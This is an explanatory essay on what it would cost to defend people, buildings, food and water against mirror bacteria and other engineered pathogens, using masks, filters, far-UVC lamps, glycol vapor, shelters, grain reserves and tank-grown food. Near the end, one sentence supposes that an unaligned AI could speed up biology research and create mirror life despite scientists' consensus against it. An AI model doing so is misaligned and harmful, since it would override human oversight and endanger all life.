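The factor of 10,000 depends on the infected person wearing a mask too. If mirror bacteria were growing in soil and plants and blowing in the wind, there would be no mask at the source, so a worker outdoors would be protected by a factor of only 100. In 100 days of work, the worker would breathe in as many bacteria as an unprotected person would in one day.

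Nobody knows whether people could survive with a 100-fold reduction in exposure, because nobody knows how many bacteria would be in the air or how many it would take to start an infection. Snyder-Beattie expects mirror bacteria to be present only in trace amounts, though perhaps almost everywhere, and sees a decent chance that a factor of 100 would keep people alive. If people needed more protection, some elastomeric respirators regularly exceed a factor of 300 or even 1,000, and some military gas masks exceed 10,000. People might also wear an improvised powered hood over an elastomeric respirator, using a vacuum cleaner or car blower to push air through a filter, but somebody would have to test the design before an emergency.

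Contaminated air would also reach people who stayed at home, so a stockpile for critical workers alone would no longer be enough. People also have to take off even the best mask to eat, drink and wash, and they can do that safely only in a room with clean air.

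## Making buildings safe to breathe in

In most outbreaks, the microbes in a room come from an infected person inside it, and a filter or lamp can remove or kill many of them before anyone else breathes them in. If the outdoor air is contaminated, as it might be with mirror bacteria, the building also has to keep that air out, which costs much more. Costs range from under a dollar per square meter for makeshift filters to about $10,000 per square meter for space built like a high-security laboratory.

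Like masks, filters, ultraviolet light and glycol vapor work on unidentified pathogens. They should also work as well on mirror bacteria as on ordinary ones, because their effect does not depend on whether a microbe's molecules are left-handed or right-handed.

### Ventilation and filtration

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, while a filter traps particles as a fan blows room air through it. Engineers compare the two by air changes per hour, the volume of clean air supplied each hour divided by the volume of the room. Lamps and vapors kill microbes without moving air, so engineers rate them in equivalent air changes, the number per hour that would remove microbes equally fast. Because clean air mixes with dirty air, one air change per hour removes about 63% of the microbes in an hour, and three remove 95%.

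If an infected person keeps releasing microbes into a room, the number in the air rises until microbes leave the air as fast as they enter it. When S microbes enter each hour and the room has λ air changes per hour, the number settles at S/λ. Doubling the air changes therefore halves the number of microbes people breathe in.

Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study, combined this model with masks. In their severe scenario, an infectious person sheds 10,000 live microbes an hour, and a single one is enough to infect somebody. One of their examples is an emergency responder who breathes 1 cubic meter of air an hour and spends 100 hours in rooms with one infectious person for every 10 cubic meters. The number of microbes this worker inhales is

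0.1 × 10,000 × 1 × 100 / (P_in × P_out × λ) = 100,000 / (P_in × P_out × λ),

where P_in is the protection factor of the worker's mask and P_out that of the infectious person's. To keep the number at 1 or below, the three terms in the denominator must multiply to at least 100,000. Two masks with a factor of 200 supply 40,000, which leaves 2.5 air changes per hour for the room. With Snyder-Beattie's more cautious factor of 100, the room would need 10. Without masks it would need 100,000, which no building could supply, so clean air in a crowded workplace adds to masks but cannot replace them.

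An average of one inhaled microbe per worker is a lenient target. If microbes reach people at random, about 63% of workers in those conditions would inhale at least one over the 100 hours. Ten times as much protection would cut that to about 10%.

Reaching 2.5 air changes an hour is cheap. Patel and colleagues assumed 16 million critical workers in the United States, each with 100 square meters of floor and a 3-meter ceiling. Ten million makeshift filters, each supplying 1,200 cubic meters of clean air an hour, would achieve that rate throughout the space. At $50 to $100 each, they would cost $0.5 to $1 billion, or 31 to 63 cents per square meter of floor.

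Making the filters would be harder than paying for them. In *Emergency Deployment of In-Room Air Filtration Systems for Pandemic Resilience*, Ng, Scott and colleagues (2025) estimated that protecting critical infrastructure worldwide with improvised filters would take about five years. Their target was ten times as much clean air as Covid-era guidance recommended. North America and northern and eastern Europe could get close to full protection in about a year, but most other regions would need much longer. Central heating and cooling systems could not make up the shortfall, because their fans and ducts cannot move enough air.

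Bringing in more outdoor air also uses a lot of energy, because the air has to be heated or cooled. Ventilating US commercial buildings entirely with outdoor air would raise their annual energy use by about a quarter, while finer filters would raise it by less than 1%.

### Far-ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet light kills microbes by damaging their genetic material and proteins. Conventional germicidal lamps can also injure skin and eyes, so installers aim the light across the room above people's heads. According to CDC's *About Germicidal Ultraviolet (GUV)*, such a system costs $1,500 to $2,500 for 500 square feet, or $32 to $54 per square meter, and usually needs new lamps every year.

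Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a wavelength of about 222 nanometers. Several studies suggest that it cannot penetrate living skin or eye cells but still destroys bacteria and viruses, because they are much smaller (Columbia News, *New Type of Ultraviolet Light Makes Indoor Air as Safe as Outdoors*). A far-UVC lamp could therefore shine directly on people in a room.

Researchers from three British universities and Columbia tested the lamps in a room-sized chamber with about three air changes per hour, while releasing *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria at a steady rate. Physics World reported a 92% reduction in bacteria, equivalent to 35 extra air changes per hour. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a post summarizing research on the technology, cites a 98.4% reduction, equivalent to 184 extra. Hospital operating rooms have about 20 air changes per hour. Both conversions follow from the S/λ rule. A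 92% reduction leaves 1/12.5 of the bacteria, so removal must have risen 12.5-fold, from 3 air changes per hour to 37.5. By the same calculation, a 98.4% reduction requires a 62.5-fold rise, to 187.5.

The lamps have also worked in a room that people were using. A Columbia team put four of them in a room where staff clean laboratory animals' cages, and compared the air on days with the lamps on and off. For safety, the airborne virus had to be harmless to people, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Far-UVC Light Can Virtually Eliminate Airborne Virus* explains. The lamps cut infectious airborne virus by 99.8%, a 500-fold reduction, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Based on its model, the team had expected about 66%, a threefold reduction. Because the gap is so large, a defender should not plan on the higher figure until others have repeated it in different rooms.

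Cleaner air does not always mean many fewer infections. An Australian trial of germicidal ultraviolet devices in communal areas showed no statistically significant drop in respiratory infections in the main comparison, though a time-series model showed a 12.2% drop (CMM's *Study Reports Mixed Results on Germicidal UV Light Effectiveness*). People can still infect each other in rooms without lamps, so a defense built on far-UVC would have to cover nearly every shared room.

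Jeff Kaufman's *Contra Binder on Far-UVC and Filtration* (2026) compares the cost of lamps and filters in a room of 30 square meters. A $500 lamp called the Aerolamp costs about $17 per square meter. In Kaufman's model, it averages 9.8 equivalent air changes per hour over 11,000 hours of use, during which it fades to 70% of its original output. Including electricity, the lamp and the cheapest filter each cost $53 over five years for each equivalent air change per hour.

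Kaufman thinks lamps do better in practice because people turn down or unplug noisy filters. Running a filter at half speed roughly doubles its cost per air change. Light also reaches farther in a large room. For 240 square meters, he estimates that the lamp costs $230 per air change, or about $270 when its fading is included, and that the best filter costs $848 at half speed.

The lamp's figure of 9.8 air changes per hour, however, is based on a median across 25 bacteria and viruses. Even a new lamp would supply only 0.4 air changes per hour against the most resistant of them, though it would supply 44 against the most sensitive. Filters catch particles by size, so their performance against an unknown pathogen is much easier to predict. Using both lamps and filters would protect against the chance that the pathogen tolerates the light.

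Some people would prefer to put conventional ultraviolet lamps inside air ducts, where they cannot hurt anyone. Kaufman objects that people spend only about a tenth of their indoor time in buildings with ducts, a rough guess based on asking three chatbots. Where there are ducts, a good filter in them already catches at least half of the particles on each pass.

Studies of far-UVC have found no acute harm to skin or eyes, according to NHS National Services Scotland, and research on cells and animals suggests that long-term exposure is unlikely to cause non-melanoma skin cancer. Nobody has yet followed large numbers of people living under the lamps for decades. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs. The Columbia team found no measurable increase in the cage-cleaning room, but ozone would build up more in a poorly ventilated home. Slides hosted by the FDA, the US drug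 and medical device regulator, describe a furnished test room at Columbia where researchers can study this by varying the ventilation from 0.2 to 10 air changes an hour.

### Glycol vapor

Triethylene glycol is an inexpensive liquid that gas companies use to dry natural gas and theaters use to make fog. Its vapor condenses on airborne droplets and inactivates the microbes in them. Releasing the vapor takes little equipment, and it spreads around corners, where light cannot reach.

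In a children's hospital between 1941 and 1944, wards with glycol vapor had 96% fewer colds than wards without it. Trials then had looser standards, so the true effect may be smaller. More recently, the EPA, the US environmental regulator, tested a glycol product called Grignard Pure on an airborne virus in a chamber. The researchers also measured how much live virus settled on the floor, to avoid counting settled virus as killed. The product had emergency approval for certain indoor spaces in six states.

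Published prices per square meter are hard to find, but we can estimate an upper limit on the cost of the liquid glycol. ASEPO's *Excerpts from Published Studies of Triethylene Glycol and Propylene Glycol* lists an exposure limit of 10 milligrams per cubic meter over eight hours. Keeping a room with a 3-meter ceiling and one air change per hour at that limit all year would take about 260 grams per square meter of floor. At an assumed $2 per kilogram, that is about 50 cents per square meter a year, and a lower concentration would cost less.

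Supply is a bigger problem than price. Covering the world's floor area at that limit would take about 70 million tonnes of glycol a year. Snyder-Beattie estimates that US production could continuously cover all the country's industrial floor space but only a fraction of its homes. Glycol also works poorly alongside open windows, because more ventilation carries the vapor away faster.

The main unknown is how breathing glycol vapor for months affects people, especially children and people with asthma. BlueDot Impact's *Systematically de-risk glycol vapors for blocking indoor airborne transmission* estimates that a focused team could settle the main questions about safety, effectiveness and deployment in 18 to 24 months for a few million dollars. That is far less than the cost of equipping buildings, and if the vapor proves safe and effective, defenders might not have to build billions of lamps.

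### The bill for every building

Buildings worldwide had 273 billion square meters of floor area in 2024, 77% of it in homes, according to GlobalABC's *Key Messages* (2026), a summary from the UN-backed alliance for the buildings sector. That is about 33 square meters per person.

Makeshift filters for all of it would cost $85 to $170 billion to buy, at 31 to 63 cents per square meter. Running them would cost more. The usual design is the Corsi-Rosenthal box, a household fan with furnace filters taped around it. Kaufman lists a five-year cost of $95 per air change in the 30-square-meter room, so 2.5 air changes would cost about $1.60 per square meter per year. Nearly all of that must be for electricity and replacement filters, since the box costs less than $100 and can serve several such rooms.

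Installing one $500 lamp for every 30 square meters would take 9.1 billion lamps. Kaufman's figure of 11,000 hours over five years comes to about six hours a day, which suits an office but not a home. A lamp running day and night would reach 11,000 hours in 15 months, and the table assumes that owners replace each lamp then.

| Method | Air changes per hour | Installation | Yearly running cost, 6 hours a day | Yearly running cost, day and night |
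|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makeshift filters | 2.5 | $85–170 billion | $0.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Far-UVC lamps | about 10 | $4.6 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $3.7 trillion |

Lamps cost much more to install but also supply about four times as many air changes. Electricity is only about 3% of their running cost, and replacement lamps make up the rest, so longer-lasting lamps would save far more than energy-efficient ones. Motion sensors would help too, since most rooms are empty for much of the day.

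These totals could be too low, because walls block light and many homes have rooms much smaller than 30 square meters. They could also be too high, because not every storeroom needs a lamp and mass production would probably lower lamp prices. The world adds about 12.7 million square meters of floor a day, according to GlobalABC's *Global Status Report*. Fitting lamps only in new buildings would cost about $77 billion a year but leave most people unprotected for decades.

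Many households could not pay their own share. A commenter on Kaufman's post calculated that an Aerolamp costs about ₦650,000 in Nigeria, more than nine months' pay at the minimum wage. Kaufman suggested a filter for about ₦120,000 instead, because it would also remove dust and pollution, but acknowledged that someone on that wage could not afford this either.

Waiting for an attack and then cleaning the buildings would be a poor way to save money. In 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to US politicians and news organizations. Decontaminating the affected offices and mail facilities cost about $320 million, and the main mail-processing center in Washington stayed closed for more than two years. Patel and colleagues' plan to put filters in every critical workplace in the country would cost two or three times as much as that cleanup. A defender would still need some capacity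 to clean, because filters would not remove spores that had already settled on desks and machinery.

### When the outdoor air is contaminated

Filters and lamps inside a room do much less against microbes that keep leaking in from outdoors. If contaminated outdoor air enters at *a* air changes per hour, and filters and lamps clean the room's air at a rate equivalent to λ air changes per hour, the indoor concentration settles at a/(a + λ) of the outdoor concentration. With leakage of 0.5 air changes per hour and a lamp providing the equivalent of 10, that is 0.5/10.5, or 1/21.

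Engineers measure larger reductions in live microbes in logs, where one log is a tenfold cut and three logs is a thousandfold cut. In the same leaky room, a thousandfold cut would take about 500 air changes per hour. It is much easier to stop outside air leaking in by blowing filtered air into the building until the pressure is higher inside than outside, so air flows outward through every crack.

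Snyder-Beattie's proposed retrofit guide would have to let randomly chosen people convert a building within two weeks and achieve three to five logs. They might make filters from household insulation, push air through them with a furnace fan, and disinfect surfaces with a solution made by running an electric current through salt water. *Surviving Mirror Life*, a manual by someone who has tested thousands of buildings for leaks, aims for five logs and an indoor pressure 25 pascals higher than outdoors.

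Leak tests of real houses show how hard that would be. A technician mounts a fan in the front door and measures the airflow needed to hold a pressure difference of 50 pascals. An existing house in the northeastern United States typically needs about 4,000 cubic feet per minute, while a Passive House, built to a strict energy-saving standard, needs 300 to 800. Flow through cracks rises with roughly the 0.65 power of the pressure, so at 25 pascals the existing house would need about 2,500 cubic feet per minute and the Passive House 190 to 510.

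Careful sealing usually removes a quarter to a third of the leaks in an older house, which would lower the required airflow to between 1,700 and 1,900 cubic feet per minute. An American furnace or air-conditioning fan moves 800 to 2,000 cubic feet per minute, but less through a thick filter, so some houses might just reach the target. In most other countries, the strongest fan in a home, if there is one, is a kitchen or bathroom fan that moves 40 to 80, so a family would have to seal and pressurize a single room.

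A pressure of 25 pascals may not be enough when it is windy. A wind of 23 kilometers per hour exerts about that much pressure when a wall stops it, and a gust of 46 kilometers per hour exerts about 100 pascals. An inner room would be safer because the rest of the house would shield it from the wind.

A purifier and a battery that could run it at low speed for nearly 13 days together cost about $350, or $35 per square meter for a 10-square-meter room. One such room for every four people in the world would cost about $720 billion. Nobody seems to have shown that such a small fan can keep the room's pressure high enough, and contaminated air would get back in if a power cut outlasted the battery.

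Sealing a room without supplying filtered air is dangerous because the carbon dioxide people exhale builds up. *CBR Threat Protection* (2020), a US government guide, reserves its highest class for rooms that filtered air both ventilates and pressurizes. A room in the next class has a filter but little or no pressurization, so contaminated air can still leak in.

Few people have tried to build such rooms. The blogger chillphysicsenjoyer, in *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, describes trying to seal a British flat with insulation foam and pressurize it with filtered air. *Surviving Mirror Life* calls for many more experiments and field tests, which are possibly urgent. Testing a few hundred ordinary homes in several countries would be cheap and would show whether the two-week plan is realistic.

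### Purpose-built shelters

David Vetter, an American boy born with severe immune deficiencies, lived for 12 years in a sterile room and a plastic isolator. He died in 1984 after a bone marrow transplant that carried an undetected virus. His case shows that a person can survive behind a sterile barrier for years, but he was one child with a hospital to look after him.

Finland and Switzerland come closest to having shelters for a whole population. Snyder-Beattie notes that all their citizens have access to bomb shelters that are also designed to withstand biological and chemical threats. The two countries' shelters cover about 0.2% of humanity, and only for as long as the stored food lasts.

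Patel and colleagues proposed two designs for buildings in a contaminated environment, one highly engineered and the other a retrofit for an ordinary house. Both rely on filtered air and keep the pressure inside higher than outside. The whole US population would need such protection for at least a year, and critical workers would also need fully enclosed suits to go outside.

One entrepreneur has designed a cheaper shelter against mirror bacteria, an inflatable plastic room inside a garage or warehouse, which blocks the wind. A fan pushes air through several high-grade filters in a row. The design is based on outdoor air containing 10 million bacteria per cubic meter, about the highest concentration on record in dust storms. Four people would need somewhat under 100,000 cubic meters of air a year, which would contain up to 10^12 bacteria. To keep the chance of even one getting in during the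 year to 1%, the filters would have to let through no more than one in 10^14, a 14-log reduction.

The planned retail price was $39,000. The materials for six people, including power, a year's food, a protective suit and equipment for sterilizing the entrance, would cost $46,400, or about $7,700 per person. Shelters for all 8.2 billion people would therefore cost about $63 trillion before labor, roughly half of the world's annual output.

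Only parts of the design have had relevant tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory measured filters in series at a plant that handled plutonium dust and found an average reduction of 12 logs and a worst case of 10, so 14 logs is an extrapolation. The designer found no experiments showing that pressure alone keeps particles out to that standard, and relied on calculations and a cleanroom engineer's opinion. The first shelter was due in early 2025, with simple tests such as whether it could hold a steady pressure. Later that year, Patel and colleagues still recommended building and testing prototypes.

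The doorway is weaker than the filters. The best suit the designer found has a protection factor of just over 50,000. In air with 10 million bacteria per cubic meter, someone who breathed 1 cubic meter during an hour outside would inhale about 200 of them. A 14-log shelter therefore gives its full protection only to people who never leave, and some people must leave to keep the power on. Critics also point out that a torn wall or a failed battery could kill everyone inside.

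A commenter argued that most pathogens would require far fewer than 14 logs. Settling for fewer would save little, because the filters and their ducts account for only $3,900 of the $46,400. Simpler entrances, cheaper walls and more people per shelter would save more.

### BSL-4 housing

BSL-4 laboratories are built to keep the most dangerous pathogens in, with sealed rooms, filtered air and lower pressure inside than outside. Workers wear pressurized suits. Housing built on the same model would have higher pressure inside to keep pathogens out. In 2020, Carl Shulman, a catastrophic risk researcher, used these laboratories to estimate what an extreme defense might cost.

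He cited construction costs of $700 to $1,200 per square foot, or about $7,500 to $12,900 per square meter. Giving each of 8.2 billion people 100 square feet, roughly the average living space he cites for India, would take 820 billion square feet and cost about $570 to $980 trillion. That is about five to eight years of world output, which is about $120 trillion a year. Protecting all existing homes to this standard would cost nearly three times as much.

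Shulman expects mass production to cut the price severalfold. Companies build few of these laboratories, so the cost of design and regulatory approval is spread over a small number. Homes would also not need the equipment for handling pathogens. But even at a fifth of the price, the total would be $115 to $200 trillion, and it would rise steeply if people also had to grow food in protected space.

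People living in such housing would still have accidents. Shulman estimates that BSL-4 laboratories have one accident per hundreds of worker-years. At one per 500 person-years, 8.2 billion people would have about 16 million accidents a year. Many would be harmless, and better training and equipment could prevent others, but a defender would still need treatments for people exposed in accidents.

Shulman guesses that some rich countries could build enough of this space with existing technology if they had years of warning and mobilized as they did for the Second World War, spending most of their output on it. He doubts that any country would do this for a speculative threat, and expects countries to have only a limited number of such buildings before a catastrophe. They might build more if they became much richer, or if the danger became obvious while they still had time.

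## Protecting food, water and ecosystems

People in filtered buildings still need food and water, most of which comes from outdoors. The world's cropland covers about 1.6 billion hectares, nearly 60 times the floor area of all buildings, or almost 2,000 square meters per person. Pasture covers another 3.2 billion hectares and forest about 4.1 billion.

Masks and staying indoors can protect people, but not wheat fields or forests. The cost of protecting fields and forests depends mostly on their area, so a measure that is cheap for a room can be unaffordable for a farm.

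### Growing food under cover

Very roughly, a simple plastic greenhouse costs $100,000 to $300,000 per hectare, and a glasshouse with automatic climate control costs $1 million to $3 million. The defender would need to cover only part of the world's cropland, because much of it is used for animal feed, fuel and fiber. A hectare of wheat with an average yield of 3.5 tonnes provides enough calories for about 14 people, so a world that ate only wheat would need about 590 million hectares.

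| Area under cover | Plastic greenhouses | Climate-controlled glasshouses |
|---|---|---|
| All cropland (1.6 billion hectares) | $160–480 trillion | $1,600–4,800 trillion |
| Wheat for everyone (590 million hectares) | $59–177 trillion | $590–1,770 trillion |

The cheapest option would take about half of the world's annual output. Greenhouses can produce more than one crop a year, which might halve the area needed, but wheat alone is not a complete diet.

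David Denkenberger, co-founder of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), expects basic greenhouses to add about $1 a day to the cost of a person's food, according to 80,000 Hours' *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone*. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $3 trillion a year. However, these greenhouses would not keep microbes out, because they are meant to keep crops warm after something has blocked the sun.

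A greenhouse in full sun overheats unless vents or fans replace its air about once a minute. If it is 4 meters high, each hectare needs 2.4 million cubic meters of air an hour. One of the makeshift filters used for buildings cleans 1,200 cubic meters an hour, so a hectare would need 2,000 of them, costing $100,000 to $200,000. At 100 watts each, filters for all the world's cropland would draw about 90 times the world's average electricity supply. Filters for just the smaller wheat area would draw more than 30 times that supply. Sealing the greenhouses and cooling them mechanically would take even more power.

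### Biosphere 2

The best-known attempt to live on food grown inside a sealed building took place at Biosphere 2, a 1.27-hectare glass and steel complex in Arizona. Eight people entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years. The complex cost about $150 million to build, or nearly $19 million per person, though much of that paid for an artificial rainforest, a small ocean and other features that a shelter would not need.

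The crew grew about four fifths of their food on a fifth of a hectare. That works out at 32 people per hectare, more than twice as many as the average wheat field could feed. But they were often hungry and lost about 16% of their body weight on average. Cloudy weather and the glass roof blocked some of the crops' light, and mites destroyed some of the crops.

Oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5% in 16 months, which made breathing as hard as at an altitude of about 4,000 meters. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The concrete walls absorbed much of the carbon dioxide the microbes released, so the plants could not turn it back into oxygen. The operators eventually had to pump oxygen in.

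A farm sealed against microbes could avoid this, because oxygen passes easily through a filter that stops bacteria. The food shortage is more worrying, because it happened to healthy volunteers who had outside power, expert advice and years to prepare. Most families would have none of these advantages if they suddenly had to grow all their food indoors.

### Diseases of one crop or animal

Most attacks on farming would not force people to put their farms under cover. Plant diseases usually infect one crop or a few related ones, so farmers can grow something else. Wheat provides nearly a fifth of the calories people eat, but more than a third of the world's crop calories go to animals, which turn only a small part of them into meat, milk and eggs. If a disease destroyed every wheat field, people could make up the loss by eating grain and soybeans now fed to livestock. Several diseases released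 together could destroy more food than this feed could replace.

Breeding a resistant variety is mostly a one-off cost. In the late 1990s, scientists in Uganda found a strain of stem rust that could attack most of the world's wheat varieties. Donors later spent roughly $90 million tracking the strain and breeding wheat that could resist it. Farmers still needed new seed, which takes several seasons to multiply.

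Surveillance gives breeders more time. The US Department of Agriculture spends roughly $400 million a year on plant health, including surveys for new pests and campaigns to eradicate them. That is about $2.50 per hectare of American cropland, and matching that rate worldwide would cost $4 billion a year. An intelligent attacker could release a disease in many places at once, so the defender would probably need more inspectors than the United States now has.

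Animal diseases can be expensive even when they rarely infect people. During Britain's foot-and-mouth outbreak in 2001, officials and farmers slaughtered more than 6 million animals, and the outbreak cost the country about £8 billion. Keeping animals indoors does not fully protect them, because barns draw in large amounts of outside air. Since 2022, American poultry farmers have lost more than 170 million birds to avian flu, many of them in large indoor barns. Some pig farms in the American Midwest filter the air entering their barns, which has reduced outbreaks of a common pig virus.

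In a severe emergency, the defender could give up most livestock. People would lose meat and milk, and many farmers would lose their living, but there would be more grain for people to eat.

### Mirror bacteria

Switching crops works only if the attacker's disease cannot infect the replacement. Mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and many plants, which makes them the hardest threat to defend against.

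Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed. It could grow and divide normally, but its molecules would not fit many of the molecules that other organisms use to recognize, attack or digest bacteria.

Adamala and colleagues, most of whom were skeptical of the danger at first, based their 2024 warning about mirror bacteria partly on how immune systems work. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. It often has to cut an invader's proteins into pieces to recognize the invader. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply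 in the body even if they were not adapted to humans.

Scientists know less about the immune systems of plants and invertebrates, but these systems seem to have similar weaknesses. Nick Talbot, one of the plant scientists who worked on the warning, thinks it very likely that a mirror bacterium could infect some plants. He says in The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* that the impact would be devastating if those plants included major food crops.

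Nobody can test these predictions on a real mirror bacterium. Michael Kay, another contributor to the warning, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Snyder-Beattie thinks that if somebody released mirror bacteria, the chance of catastrophe would be more than 10%, but not necessarily more than 80%.

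The cost of defense depends heavily on whether the bacteria could find enough to eat. Many nutrients in nature have a handedness too, and a mirror bacterium could not use most of them. Modeling described in Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* suggests that this would make it hard for the bacteria to survive in the wild, though other researchers think the work may underestimate the danger. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge the handicap but think that nutrients without a handedness are common enough in many environments, including inside hosts. Snyder-Beattie expects the bacteria to be widespread but rare. If the modeling is right, a defender might have to deal with local outbreaks instead of a contaminated planet, and most of the costs below would not arise.

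Scientists also disagree about research policy. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China builds mirror-image molecules, replied to the warning in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025). Zhu hopes that such molecules will lead to new drugs and to enzymes that break down plastic, but warns that some could be toxic or become pollutants (Smithsonian Magazine). In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Zhu describes mirror organisms as "far beyond the reach of present-day science." The biochemist Sven Klussmann also thinks it is too early to restrict research, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

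In *Building Decision Points Into Research*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in which scientists would stop at agreed points to weigh the risks, rather than an outright ban. Two of those colleagues, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the 2024 warning. None of these proposals depends on mirror bacteria being harmless.

In November 2026, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND estimated that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also considered it at least ten years away, but noted that focused effort and technical advances could shorten that time. A team writing in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. An unaligned AI would not be bound by that consensus, and it might create mirror life sooner than human scientists would if it could speed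 up biological research.

Mirror bacteria might also take time to spread. Snyder-Beattie pointed out that bacteria that infect only plants can take more than a year to cross an orchard. Insects and travelers could carry mirror bacteria much faster, but the defender might still have months or years between the first infected field and the loss of most harvests.

### Food reserves

Reserves would have to feed people until other sources of food were ready. Mike Hinge of ALLFED estimated in Hear This Idea's *Mike Hinge on Feeding Everyone in a Disaster* that the world needs 1.8 to 2 billion tonnes of dry food a year. Cereal stocks of about 900 million tonnes would last about six months if people ate all the grain and none spoiled.

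The stocks are very unevenly distributed. China holds roughly half of the world's grain reserves. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the United States has enough food for about 18 months even at the worst point in the harvest cycle, because its supply chain contains so much animal feed. Just after a harvest, the supply might last closer to six years. Many European countries have about six months' worth.

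Another 2 billion tonnes of grain would feed the world for an extra year and, at an assumed $250 per tonne, cost $500 billion, or about $60 per person. Storage at $20 per tonne would add $40 billion a year. Packaged food that keeps for decades is much more expensive. The designer of the inflatable shelter budgeted $1,200 per person for a year's supply, which would come to about $10 trillion for everyone.

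Buying the grain quickly would drive up its price and leave poor people hungry. If governments set aside an extra 5% of each cereal harvest, about 150 million tonnes a year, they would need 13 years to store 2 billion tonnes. They could build the stores faster by paying farmers to raise fewer animals. The grain would have to be kept dry and guarded, and spread across many sites because a few giant warehouses would be easy targets.

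### Food without fields

Snyder-Beattie's team wanted to know how bad a farming catastrophe could be. Listing possible attacks might have helped an attacker, so a researcher assumed the worst outcome, in which every crop dies at the worst possible time and nobody can ever grow crops again. The team expected this to be hopeless and planned to ease the scenario until people could survive it. But the researcher found that the United States could feed its whole population for 500 years.

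The food would come from bacteria that eat natural gas. Workers would bubble the gas through tanks of water, filter out the bacteria and add vitamins and minerals. Companies already make fish feed this way. Feeding all Americans would take about 15% of the country's gas production, 6% of its electricity and about $500 billion of equipment. Snyder-Beattie gave the cost as $200 billion and later corrected it.

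If food is grown in tanks instead of fields, the cost of defending it depends on the number of people fed rather than the area farmed. Nord and Bryson (2021), who compared ways of feeding people in space, found that growing single-celled organisms on chemicals takes 100 to 1,000 times less energy, volume and water than growing crops. The energy saving matters less on Earth, where farmers get sunlight for free. But tanks are much easier to wall off than fields, and their operators already have to keep unwanted microbes out.

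The American plan would be hard to extend to the whole world. At about $1,500 per person, the equipment would cost $12 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. It would also use about nine tenths of the world's natural gas and a fifth of its electricity. If the United States used all its gas for food, it could feed about 2.3 billion people. Most other countries would need to import food or gas, or find other ways to feed people.

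ALLFED's *Food Without Agriculture* lists other raw materials for food, including wood, crop stalks, coal, petroleum, waste and carbon dioxide. Paper mills, for example, could be converted to break wood down into sugar. ALLFED believes that such foods could meet all of the world's calorie needs and most of its nutritional needs, but still wants somebody to build pilot plants and obtain regulatory approval.

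Current production is tiny by comparison. *Displacing fishmeal with protein derived from stranded methane*, a Stanford study, found that existing technology could turn methane from American landfills, sewage plants and oil and gas sites into protein equal to 14% of the global fishmeal market. That is about 700,000 tonnes a year, or less than 0.04% of the food the world needs.

Speed may therefore be a bigger problem than cost. The $12 trillion of equipment is more than a third of what the world invests in a year, and grain stocks would last only six months. Storing an extra year of grain would triple the time available to build it, for about a twenty-fourth of the price of the tanks. Working designs, trained staff and a few full-size plants would also help, and cost far less than building everything in advance.

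### Clean water

Water is much cheaper to protect than food because people drink very little of it. Boiling 5 liters takes about half a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs about 7 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Boiling that much every day for each person on Earth would cost about $210 billion a year, but much of this would not be extra spending because many people already boil or treat their water. Heat and chlorine should kill mirror bacteria as easily as ordinary ones.

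A defender could also provide clean water for washing by filtering it through the membranes used in desalination plants. These membranes hold back salt, so they also stop bacteria, and they produce fresh water for roughly 50 cents to $1 per cubic meter. Supplying everyone with 100 liters a day would cost $150 to $300 billion a year. Pipes would cost extra, and about 2 billion people do not have a safe water supply at home.

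Deep groundwater needs less treatment because soil and rock filter the rain that feeds it, which can take more than a century to reach an old aquifer. A drilled well with a hand pump costs around $10,000 in much of Africa and serves about 250 people, so wells for everyone in the world would cost about $330 billion. Deeper wells would cost more, and some places have no suitable aquifer. Deep wells can still be contaminated. About half of the wells that tap water more than 12,000 years old also contain traces of recent rain, some of which may leak in along the well. Owners would still have to seal and test their wells.

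Irrigation uses about 2,800 cubic kilometers of water a year. Treating that water with the same membranes would cost $1.4 to $2.8 trillion a year, and contaminated dust and rain would still fall on the crops.

### Cleaning contaminated land

Gruinard Island shows how hard it is to remove microbes from soil. In 1942 and 1943, British scientists tested anthrax weapons on sheep on this Scottish island of about 200 hectares. The spores survived for more than four decades. In 1986, contractors soaked about 4 contaminated hectares with 280 tonnes of formaldehyde diluted in 2,000 tonnes of seawater. They also removed the most contaminated topsoil. A flock of sheep then grazed there without falling ill, and the government declared the island safe in 1990.

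The work cost about £500,000, or roughly $190,000 per treated hectare at the exchange rate of the time. At that price, treating the world's cropland would cost about $300 trillion. It would also use more than 2,000 years' worth of the world's formaldehyde production.

Formaldehyde would not save a farm from mirror bacteria, even if the supply were unlimited, because it kills the ordinary microbes and small animals that keep soil fertile. Mirror bacteria could also return from a neighboring field on an insect or in the wind, whereas anthrax spores mostly stay where they fall. Treating land makes sense for a small patch with a clear edge, such as the site of a first outbreak, if somebody finds it in time.

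### What remains undefended

Snyder-Beattie ranks threats to agriculture and the environment well below direct threats to people. Farmers can switch to other crops or engineer resistant ones, but nobody can quickly engineer people to be resistant. Food can also be produced in tanks. Environmental damage tends to be slow, and he notes that even if all photosynthesis stopped, the air would hold enough oxygen for about 1,000 years.

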